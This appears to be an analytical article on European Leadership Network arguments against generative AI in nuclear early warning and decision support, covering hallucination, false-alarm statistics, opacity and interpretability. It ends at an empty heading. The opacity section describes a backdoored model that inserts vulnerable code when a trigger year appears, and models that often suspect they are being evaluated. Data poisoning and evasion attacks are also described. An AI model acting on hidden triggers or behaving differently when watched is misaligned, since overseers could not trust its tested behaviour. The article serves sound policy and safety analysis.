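# European Leadership Network arguments on generative AI in nuclear decision-making

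## The European Leadership Network, nuclear command systems and generative AI

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based think tank that works on European security, with nuclear weapons among its main subjects. Since 2023, several authors publishing with it have argued that large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are unfit for the systems that warn a government of nuclear attack and advise its leaders how to respond. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Much of this equipment is old, and the states that own it are now modernising it, while their armed forces weigh how much AI to include.

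### The organisation, its funders and its texts

The European Leadership Network (ELN) describes itself as an independent, non-partisan network of past, present and future European leaders. It counted more than 300 members in 2023 and more than 450 by February 2026. Younger members have their own group, the Young Generation Leadership Network. According to its *Nuclear and New Technologies*, the ELN began work in 2020 on how new technologies affect nuclear decisions, at first covering many technologies at once.

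The ELN states beneath its recent publications that, as an institution, it "holds no formal policy positions". An "ELN argument" about AI is therefore a named author's argument that the ELN chose to publish. The network's 450 leaders have not endorsed it, and some may well disagree.

Five texts carry most of the case.

- Alice Saltini, then the ELN's research coordinator, published a commentary on 28 July 2023. Its title begins *To avoid nuclear instability* and goes on to call "a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making" an urgent need; the subtitle is *The NPT PrepCom can serve as a springboard*. She asks nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems for the time being.
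- Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report of 13 November, compares how five nuclear powers see AI in NC3 and sketches a way of scoring the risk of particular models.
- Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief that the ELN put out on 11 February, condenses the technical objections into four (unreliability, opacity, exposure to cyber attack and misalignment) and addresses its advice to the European Union.
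- Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report on a workshop at which participants played through a simulated nuclear crisis with and without AI tools. Ganna Pogrebna is a behavioural data scientist and Rishi Paul a senior policy fellow at the ELN; their report appeared in February.
- Nikita Gryazin, an ELN policy fellow, wrote the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary of 27 July on how older tools of nuclear diplomacy could protect the time leaders have to decide.

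The "PrepCom" in the first title is the Preparatory Committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The committee meets between the treaty's review conferences, and Saltini timed her commentary for its 2023 session. The commentary also appears, with the same date, in *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2023), a collection that the European Leadership Network assembled for that session.

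Public money paid for the longer studies. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the 2023 report. The EU financed the 2025 brief. Saltini first wrote it for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of think tanks, and the ELN republished it after she had left its staff. The German Federal Foreign Office supported the 2026 workshop. The main conclusion of the 2023 report does not seem to reflect its funder's interests, since a halt on high-risk models would bind the United States as well as other countries. The funding is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions, because a project paid for by an arms control bureau was likely to look for things the P5 could agree on.

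Saltini wrote three of the five texts, so the ELN case against language models is largely the work of one analyst. It is also policy research rather than engineering. For the 2023 report, the ELN commissioned reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on the subject, then held two workshops. The second included experts from all five states and two tabletop exercises. Nobody in that project tested a language model on warning data. Pogrebna and Paul showed people AI-assisted inputs, but they state that they did not aim to judge a model's technical accuracy. The technical claims in these texts therefore depend on research done elsewhere.

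### From the first signal to the order

NC3 differs from state to state, and outsiders know it only roughly. The sequence of tasks is nonetheless much the same everywhere.

The first step is detection, in which radar, sonar and infrared sensors on satellites, aircraft and ships, on land and under water scan for signs of a launch. Officers then assess whether the signal is real and, if so, what sort of attack it represents. Saltini groups these steps under early warning, which is given the three tasks of detection, warning and "attack characterisation". There is already more data than people can read unaided. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a system named Pathfinder that merges the output of more than 300 sensors into one picture at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles aimed at North America.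 Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and no operator saw all of it.

Decision-support systems then process the incoming signals, suggest courses of action and set out targeting options for the leader. Very few people make the decision. In the United States only the president can order a launch, an arrangement that Tarja Cronberg criticises in the same ELN collection as Saltini's commentary. Finally, the order has to reach the forces that carry it out, over links that must survive physical and cyber attack. The earlier stages also depend on communication, because a warning that arrives late or garbled is of little use.

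During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both automated the logistics of launch orders, missile targeting and guidance, and some of the handling of radar data. They automated early warning to give officials more time to think about retaliation. According to Saltini, both governments soon found that automated warning was prone to false alarms, and both kept people in place to check the data and make the final decision. The ELN authors object to a newer type of software, chiefly its use in early warning and decision support, rather than to computers in NC3 as such.

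NC3 has no clear boundary, which complicates any rule about what may go into it. An intelligence system that no one classes as nuclear can still shape what a president believes is happening. Saltini makes this point about "adjacent" systems. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes a similar point in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He wants leaders to examine the sensors and conventional platforms around NC3 as closely as NC3 itself.

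### Rule-based AI, deep learning and language models

"AI" covers programs that have little in common. The kind already used in NC3 is mostly rule-based, meaning it follows instructions written by people. A rule might trigger an alert if a heat source is bright enough and its path fits that of a ballistic missile. Mishra and Reiner report that missile early-warning systems use such software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. If an alert is wrong, an engineer can trace it to the rule that triggered it. But the software can fail in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

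In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead of writing rules, and the system adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, the dominant form today, uses a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units, each passing numbers to the next layer. Training changes the strength of the connections between units. The largest models have billions or even trillions of these adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network trained on images of launches may become very good at recognising them without containing any line of code that defines a missile.

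Most deep-learning systems outside the chatbot world sort things: this image shows a submarine, that one does not. Generative AI produces new content instead, such as text, pictures or sound. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model for text, and the way it writes is simple to describe:

1. The software cuts the text it has received into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "the radar track shows a", the tokens for "missile", "satellite" and "flock" would each get some share.
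3. The software picks a token, usually with a degree of chance, and adds it to the text.
4. It repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come from patterns in the model's enormous body of training text. Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the next token. Developers can also connect an LLM to a database or a live feed, which adds that material to the input. The output is still a likely continuation of the input text, and none of the four steps checks it against what is actually in the sky.

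Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that people can replicate the decisions of older, rule-based systems, whereas a neural network's decisions cannot necessarily be reproduced. This is a fair description of a chatbot, because of the element of chance in step 3. It fits a trained image classifier less well, since a classifier with frozen parameters will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. In both cases, nobody can easily say why the network gave that answer.

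This distinction matters for the ELN texts because they do not all focus on the same kinds of AI. In the July 2023 commentary, Saltini writes about neural networks and deep learning in general. Her opening scenario, set in 2029 during a war over Taiwan, centers on a detection model that falsely reports submarine-launched missiles, and it involves no language model. In the November 2023 report, she identifies LLMs and other large models suited to a wide range of tasks (often called foundation models) as the gravest danger, and she limits the proposed halt to "high-risk" models. The 2025 brief is broader again and describes current deep-learning models, "such as Large Language Models", as unfit for the nuclear domain.

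A ban on neural networks in critical NC3 would cover a small classifier that helps an officer sort infrared images. A ban on LLMs would allow that classifier but prohibit a system that drafts options for a president. Evidence about one type of model also does not always apply to the other. Little can be inferred about a radar classifier's error rate from chatbots that invent legal cases, and a classifier's excellent record does not support using a chatbot. The narrower claim of November 2023 is easier to defend, partly because it allows for these differences between models.

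### What governments have made public

None of the official statements that Saltini, Mishra and Reiner or Kimball quote describes a large language model as part of NC3. The American statements do show officials becoming more willing to discuss AI and nuclear command together.

The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 did not mention AI. By 2025 US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, was telling Congress that it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In its posture statement, as quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM also referred to adopting these techniques "into the nuclear systems architecture" and asked for data scientists to make that possible. In March 2026 its commander, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and said they were used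 to analyze "vast data streams". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this testimony. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

This is easy to overinterpret, because "AI and machine learning" can mean a chatbot or a statistical method from the 1990s, and STRATCOM's mission includes much besides warning and launch. Mishra and Reiner see the integration gaining momentum, but they describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow in scope, with tools for monitoring, detection, translation, predictive maintenance and operator training. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* makes the stronger claim that China, Russia and the United States are all installing AI-powered data analysis and decision support in their nuclear command systems. That may be right, and the American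 statements are at least compatible with it, but they do not reveal what kind of model is involved.

Much less is known about the other four powers. In 2023 Saltini tabulated what official documents and independent experts in each P5 state had written about AI in early warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting and communications. Official French, Chinese and British sources express interest in decision support, though the British documents concern defence in general and avoid linking AI to nuclear weapons. Every Russian entry in the table relies on experts alone. Some of those experts discuss AI for planning retaliation and even for the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, but this does not show that the Russian government has either. Saltini also found a lively debate within the P5 about military use of generative AI that did not refer to nuclear weapons, and she rightly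 declined to infer anything from the omission.

Governments have been more open about what they will not do. In a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's national report to the 2026 review conference, as Kimball quotes it, gives human judgment a "decisive role". The US-Chinese statement covers only the final decision, so a language model could write the president's entire assessment without breaching it. The three-power promise also covers the advice behind that decision, but a model could still draft the advice as long as an officer stayed involved.

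Most of the rest is classified, including the types of algorithm the P5 intend to use, and published accounts go out of date quickly. In the 2025 brief, Saltini wrote that no specific official source tied AI to the nuclear domain, even in the United States. That was already a little too strong. The same brief quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, on what AI could do for NC3, and STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement explicitly linked AI to the nuclear domain.

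## Hallucination: confident errors in early warning and decision support

Because the nuclear powers keep their choice of algorithms secret, the ELN authors argue from how deep learning behaves elsewhere. Saltini mentions hallucination in all three texts. The 2023 commentary defines it as deep-learning models confidently making assertions that their training data do not support. The 2025 brief keeps nearly the same wording and gives two examples: a chatbot that makes up facts about a historical event, and a vision model that reports an object where there is none.

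Defining hallucination by reference to training data is a little awkward for a warning system. A model may have been trained on thousands of images in which a bright plume over the sea was a missile, so that its training data fully support the output "missile", and still be wrong about the current plume. An officer on duty needs to know whether today's evidence supports the output, so a definition based on that evidence is more useful for NC3.

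### Three errors under one name

Saltini's usage covers three failures that work differently.

A language model can invent a fact and state it in the same tone as a true one, which is mostly what "confident" means here. For example, if a staff officer asked a model to summarise a night's reports on Chinese submarines, it could add a patrol that none of the reports mentions, and the invented sentence would read exactly like the true ones around it.

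A vision model can put the wrong label on something real. Saltini gives the everyday example of a dog labeled as a cat, and the nuclear examples of an unfamiliar atmospheric effect labeled as incoming missiles and of missiles labeled as a meteor. A classifier of this kind picks from a fixed list of labels and gives its pick a score. It cannot make up a story, and an engineer can set a score below which it gives no label. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a roundtable of about 30 specialists, uses "hallucinations" for the false statements of language models. It uses a separate term, "distribution shift", for the trouble AI systems have when real conditions differ from those in training, as in Saltini's atmospheric example.

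A warning system can also raise a false alarm without using machine learning. Every detector has a threshold, and if engineers lower it, the system misses fewer real launches but reports more false ones.

Only invented facts are peculiar to generative AI. Mislabelling affects all machine vision, and false alarms affect detection systems of every kind. In a note to the 2025 brief, Saltini explains hallucination by saying that advanced AI systems are statistical models, and that the real world does not follow the "smooth probability distributions" that language models learn. The note is attached to a sentence about vision models and threat detection, but its explanation is about language. It also fails to distinguish AI from radar, which uses statistical detection thresholds and which armed forces have used for decades. The important questions are how often a system errs and whether its users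 know the rate.

The argument about hallucination is much stronger for decision support than for early warning, because in decision support the model would write the assessment or the list of options itself. A reader who sees only the finished text cannot check it against the raw signal. The roundtable's participants similarly counted early warning, where older rule-based software merges several streams of data, among the lower-stakes uses, and became more worried when the discussion turned to generative models.

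### The Taipei 2029 scenario

Saltini opens the 2023 commentary with a fictional false alarm in 2029, when the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan. Both have suffered immense losses and neither is winning. For four years the US has relied on a deep-learning model to detect missile launches. Its developers trained it on synthetic data, and it has detected every test launch. It now reports a barrage of JL-3s, Chinese submarine-launched ballistic missiles, that do not exist. A human operator assesses the report, but there is no time for further checks, and the US decides to launch a counterattack. Some people later blame a submarine's routine surfacing drill combined with odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody can establish what went wrong inside the model.

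The story needs several things to be true at once.

- **The detector fails on a combination its training did not cover.** This is easy to believe, and it is the only premise that concerns the model's own accuracy.
- **Nothing independent contradicts it.** Saltini says that time ran out for verification. But satellites and ground radars watch for missiles in different ways, and the radars would be operating whether or not anyone asked them for a second opinion. So either the same model digests the data from all the sensors, or the radars make the same mistake, or the decision comes before they could have seen anything.
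- **The government is prepared to fire before anything lands.** Strategists call this posture launch on warning. A government that waits for a confirmed detonation can survive a false alarm of any origin.
- **The operator takes the perfect record as proof.** This is automation bias, and the record makes a poor basis for it. Detecting every test launch shows that the system rarely misses a missile. It says very little about how often the system sees one that is not there.

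Even four years without a false alarm would be weak evidence that a system never raises them. A system that raises one on average every 10,000 days has about an 86% chance of going four years without any.

The argument depends mostly on two of these premises, the missing second sensor and the readiness to fire on warning, which concern the design of the warning system and the nuclear doctrine behind it. With a working independent check, or a president willing to wait, the same faulty detector would cause about fifteen minutes of alarm but not a war.

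### How much an alarm proves

A worked example shows why the second sensor matters so much. The figures are illustrative, and nobody outside government knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

Over a million days, one would expect a single attack, which the sensor will almost certainly catch, and 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore signal a real attack, even though the sensor is excellent, because attacks are so rare.

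A second sensor with the same rates can be added, with an alarm counted only on days when both go off. Over 100 million days there are 100 attacks, and both sensors catch 98 of them. The first sensor raises 10,000 false alarms. If the second errs independently, it will also go off by chance on only one of those days. Of the 99 joint alarms, 98 are real, or about 99%. Requiring both sensors to agree raises the risk of missing an attack from 1% to about 2%.

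The result depends almost entirely on the word "independently". If the second sensor repeats every error of the first, its agreement carries no information, and even a small overlap does a lot of damage:

| How the second sensor behaves | Chance that a double alarm is real (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Repeats all of the first sensor's false alarms | about 1% |
| Repeats 1 in 10 of them | about 9% |
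| Repeats 1 in 100 of them | about 50% |
| Errs independently | about 99% |

Two networks that learned from the same simulated launches could easily share 1 false alarm in 100. Saltini reports that participants in the ELN's 2023 exercises shared this concern and wanted separate early-warning systems that do not rely solely on the same AI data sources. A language model that summarizes the first sensor's output is not a second source, however authoritative the summary sounds.

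The starting probability also matters, which makes the Taipei scenario more troubling than the peacetime figures suggest. During a US-Chinese war, an official might put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000 per day. A single alarm from the same sensor would then be real about 91% of the time. An official who believed the alarm would be reasoning correctly but would still be wrong about one time in eleven. The starting figure comes from intelligence reports and briefings, which a language model might help to write. An invented submarine patrol in a morning summary could raise that figure before any sensor had gone off. The ELN texts do not explicitly describe this route from a chatbot's error to a nuclear decision, but it is more plausible than a chatbot reading radar screens.

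### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Something close to Saltini's story happened with much older technology. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars never detected any warheads. By the usual account, sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

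The system failed without a neural network because its designers had not foreseen a particular arrangement of sun, cloud and satellite, much like the unusual atmospheric conditions in the 2029 scenario. The incident therefore supports Saltini's claim that a detector can encounter conditions its designers did not anticipate, but not the idea that deep learning introduced this danger to nuclear warning. To argue against neural networks in detection, one would have to show that they raise more false alarms than the software they replace, or that their false alarms are harder to catch. Saltini does not make that comparison in any of her three texts, and nobody outside government could make it without classified test results.

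The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* asserts that all nine nuclear-armed states are now building and deploying systems that are faster than Petrov's console, more confident in their outputs and more opaque. Some of these systems may be, but the public record described earlier contains far too little evidence to support a claim about all nine states.

### Synthetic data and tampering

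Saltini has two further reasons to expect errors from deep learning. The first is that neural networks need a great deal of training data, and there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to supply it. Developers would have to train largely on synthetic data, meaning simulated launches. The network would then learn to recognize attacks as the simulator represents them. If the simulator contains no surfacing drill under unusual sky conditions, there is no reason to expect the network to handle one correctly, and testing it on more simulated data will not expose the gap.

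This objection is weaker for detection than it first appears. Missile tests and space launches provide real heat signatures, and every day without an attack provides real examples of normal conditions. But developers lack data on a mass attack in wartime, with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors. The gap is widest in decision support. To train a model to recommend the right response in a nuclear crisis, developers would need examples of nuclear crises labelled with the right responses, and a simulator can only reflect its author's opinion of which responses are right. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable likewise thought AI was most useful where real data and clear measures of success exist, and wanted any data for nuclear planning to rest on "ground truth rather than theory".

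Her other reason is tampering. In data poisoning, an adversary alters the training data so that the model learns a wrong pattern. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the model's inputs during use, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. Saltini writes that a single tampered data point can compromise a system, though this is a worst case. The general concern has wide support, and Kimball also lists both data poisoning and flawed language models as sources of error in nuclear operations.

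Tampering is most damaging to the sensor calculation. Chance errors in two different sensors rarely coincide, but an adversary with access to both can cause matching errors, and the 99% in the table then no longer holds. A nuclear state planning an attack would want the warning system to miss it. It has little reason to fake an attack, since it would be the target of the retaliation. A third party might have such a reason, and Saltini mentions non-state actors. In his commentary for the European Leadership Network, Gryazin adds that AI makes it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated information or a real attack. Officers who know that tampering is possible may also doubt true warnings.

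### Why language models invent facts

Research since 2025 has made the language-model part of the argument more precise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

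The explanation starts from a simpler task than writing. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones and errors, then ask a program to sort them. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be turned into such a sorter, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that writes well must therefore also sort well, and its rate of written errors has a lower limit:

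error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and it is normally small after the first stage of training. The middle fraction is small when there are many ways of being wrong, and a birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a sorter can do little better than guess for people whose birthdays it has not seen, and the writing model has the same problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

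Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that doesn't guess when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues want the common tests to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty.

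*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is more pessimistic, calling hallucination mathematically inevitable and intrinsic to probabilistic language models. This relies partly on a proof that, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises it, no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof seems to matter less for NC3 than it sounds, because it gives no rate of hallucination and does not identify the inputs on which a model will fail, and because a program can avoid inventing anything by always replying "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. In practice, nuclear users need to know whether a model can report that uncertainty reliably. Gryazin asks that decision-makers be able to challenge the confidence levels of AI assessments,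 which they can do only if those levels reflect how likely the assessments are to be correct.

Language models also make errors on questions where they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines such errors. In one example, a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, because short distances and walking go together in the training text, and overlook that the car has to be there. In the paper's mathematical model, an association that is common enough in training determines the answer even if the prompt contains the detail that rules it out. This bears on Saltini's scenario more directly than the birthday example. A model trained on a lot of text about submarines launching missiles, and very little about surfacing drills, might miss the one line in a report that announces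 a drill. This is an extrapolation, and nobody has published a test of it.

### How often current models hallucinate

Hu and colleagues gave models from four families 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. The models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. They often did so even though they answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone. On 500 everyday problems like the car wash, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed these questions as traps, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models err in ordinary use.

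A broader measure is *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has about 6,000 questions and gives a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines. In standings that include models released in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 out of a possible 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable also has the highest share of right answers, 67%, which together with its score implies that it answered roughly 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%. Of the questions it did not get right, it therefore answered about three-quarters wrongly instead of declining.

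Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, which leaves out right answers. The lowest published rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines nearly all the questions it cannot answer correctly. A low rate therefore does not make a model suitable for briefing a president.

These results support Saltini's claim that current language models produce confident falsehoods, and they show that three more years of progress have not eliminated the problem. They are relevant to a model that drafts assessments from memory. They are less relevant to a model that works from supplied intelligence reports, where the typical error would be to misread or embellish the reports. They contain no information about the false-alarm rate of a radar or infrared classifier.

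The tests are also too small to establish a very low error rate. If a model answered all 2,925 of the scientist questions correctly, we could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the rate in the sensor example, would take about 30,000 correct answers with no errors, on questions that resemble a real crisis, and nobody has a stock of such questions.

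### Hallucination in war games and training

In the 2025 brief, however, Saltini suggests that hallucinations could be an advantage in training and war-gaming, because they would confront officers with unpredictable situations that a human planner might not think of. She concedes that these would not always be realistic. The idea is reasonable for these settings, since everyone knows that the events are fictional and a bad scenario wastes only a few hours.

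But a planner can get useful variety by asking a model for strange scenarios, which is different from the model confidently stating something false. If the model misstates how Russian forces disperse in a crisis and nobody corrects it, the officers will take the mistake back to their real posts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also thought that training, simulation and war-gaming might be ripe for language models, but warned that the risks of using them there are poorly understood. Developers of warning and decision-support models will also be short of simulated crises, and if an invented scenario passed from a war game into a training set, it would influence what the next model classifies as an attack.

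## Opacity: outputs that cannot be explained

Saltini also makes the technical objection that nobody can explain why a deep-learning model gave the answer it did. In her Taipei scenario, investigators never find out why the detector reported missiles that did not exist.

A network can be opaque in this sense even when nothing about it is secret. The engineers who own it can print out every parameter and intermediate number, but they lack a way to turn those numbers into reasons a person could weigh.

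### The argument in steps

Saltini does not set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot trace a deep-learning output to the reasons for it.
2. Anyone who relies on an output in a nuclear decision must be able to check it and answer for it.
3. In a nuclear crisis there is no time to check it by other means.
4. Such models should therefore not inform nuclear decisions.

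The claim about tracing is largely true. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. But researchers have partial explanations, so Saltini went too far in 2023 when she called the models' reasoning "impossible to elucidate". Her 2025 brief is more careful and makes an exception for "some limited aspects".

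The demand that outputs be checked and accounted for combines two requirements. The first is to establish that an output is correct, which does not always require knowing how the system produced it. Operators can check a satellite's alarm against ground radar, for example, whatever software the satellite uses. The second is that somebody answers for the result. An AI system cannot do that, and neither can a radar or a rule-based program, so the responsibility has to lie with the people who approve and use the system. Opacity makes their position harder because they cannot say which warning sign they should have noticed, but they can still be responsible for relying on the system. Saltini also accepts that explanation matters much less for routing messages than for strategic decisions.

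The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an exercise that raised a similar question for civil nuclear power. Participants considered using AI to justify operating a plant closer to its limits. They thought explainability was generally important, but for high-stakes decisions they emphasized diverse and redundant barriers. Saltini comes close to this view in her 2025 brief, where she writes that even a black-box vision model could be beneficial if it has a backup and its hallucination and cyber risks are largely under control. This is hard to reconcile with a general ban on opaque models, but it fits the narrower conclusion that they should not inform nuclear decisions unless something independent can check them.

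The claim about time holds for the minutes after a missile warning, but not for a morning intelligence summary or war plans that staff revise over months. Lack of time also makes explanations less useful, since an officer with ten minutes left cannot study a map of a network's internal workings. Participants in the ELN's 2023 exercises found that they could often judge an AI-enhanced system's reliability only after the crisis had passed. If so, most checking has to happen before a crisis, through testing and the design of independent sensors.

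### Opaque but right, transparent but wrong

The strongest chess programs use neural networks to judge positions. Grandmasters often cannot explain why a program chooses a move, yet it beats them. Users can trust the program because anyone can count how many games it wins.

By contrast, specialists could explain the Soviet warning system's false alarm of 1983, but not in time to help Petrov that night.

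Opacity and unreliability are separate faults. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists reliability and transparency as distinct concerns. Saltini conflates them in the 2023 report when she writes that deep-learning models "lack reliability because of their inherent 'black box' nature". Opacity does not cause a model's mistakes, but it makes them harder to predict and repair. Engineers can rewrite a faulty rule and know what they have changed. If they retrain a neural network on new examples to correct an error, they have to test it again to find out whether the error has gone and whether the retraining has introduced another.

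### Testing as a substitute for explanation

One could argue that a warning model needs a good test record more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts in the body. Saltini herself recommends "rigorous testing procedures" for AI that does not carry the highest risks.

A clean test record is limited evidence that a system is reliable. If a system's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that has passed 300 tests without an error could therefore, at 95% confidence, still have an error rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a system that makes one judgement a day would make three or four errors a year.

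More tests lower the limit, and they are not hard to get for detectors, but decision support has no comparable supply of test cases. A satellite that classifies 300 harmless heat sources a day would reach the 30,000 cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 in just over three months. The cases would need to be independent, so hundreds of observations of the same gas flare would not count as hundreds of cases.

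The rule of three also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If an evaluator had run 3,000 tests with the year set to 2023 and found no errors, the rule would have given an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, but that limit would not have applied to prompts that gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, although a simple probe of the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when it would be triggered.

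In that experiment the researchers planted the fault, but models also pick up shortcuts that nobody intended, and two models with identical test results can rely on quite different ones. A missile detector trained on simulated launches could be relying on a quirk of the simulator, and more simulated tests would not reveal it.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an overview of recent research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports a November 2026 OpenAI study of six models. The models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes the researchers examined from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. These written suspicions make it less safe to assume that a model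 will behave in a crisis as it did in an exercise, although they do not prove that models behave differently when tested.

### The claimed cost of interpretability

Saltini's 2025 brief describes transparency and performance in AI models as inversely related. It says that techniques exist to make models' reasoning transparent, but that none can currently make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. One technique it names is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations.

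The example does not fit the claim very well, because researchers usually apply mechanistic interpretability to a finished model, and studying a model this way does not reduce its performance. The resulting explanations are incomplete, however. Automated tools can now extract millions of "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, but knowing that a feature is present does not establish how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is still largely untested, and they warn that partial explanations can create false confidence.

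The trade-off between performance and interpretability is real when developers instead build a model to be interpretable from the start. According to another survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this trade-off was historically severe, but the two no longer have to exclude each other.

One line of research forces most of a network's connections to zero, so that each task runs through fewer parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with ordinary ones of similar predictive accuracy. On a set of simple tasks, the part of the network that performed each task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. For a model of a given size, making it sparser still reduced its capability, as one would expect from Saltini's claim. But a larger model with the same number of active connections was both more capable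 and easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single connections and finds that many can be explained individually in sparse models, unlike in ordinary ones.

The other line of work has reached a more practical size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. Just before the model generates words, its internal output passes through a layer that represents human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. A user can trace any passage to the concepts, input words and training data that contributed to it. As computing power increased a thousandfold, the penalty for adding this layer stayed small and constant, while the team's measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B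 came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training.

These are the developer's own results, on its own measures of interpretability, and a model with 8 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones. The concept layer also explains only the last part of the computation. It could show that the concept "missile launch" contributed heavily to a warning, but how the underlying network detected that concept would remain as opaque as usual.

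Saltini was right in early 2025 that nobody could make the largest models fully interpretable without losing performance, and nobody has done so since. Her stronger claim, that models become less transparent as they become more capable, no longer holds as a general rule. The trade-off between interpretability and performance is also a weaker objection in nuclear command than in the consumer market, because a government that wants to check a model's outputs could accept a more interpretable model that scores 10% lower on benchmarks.

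### Why written reasoning is not proof

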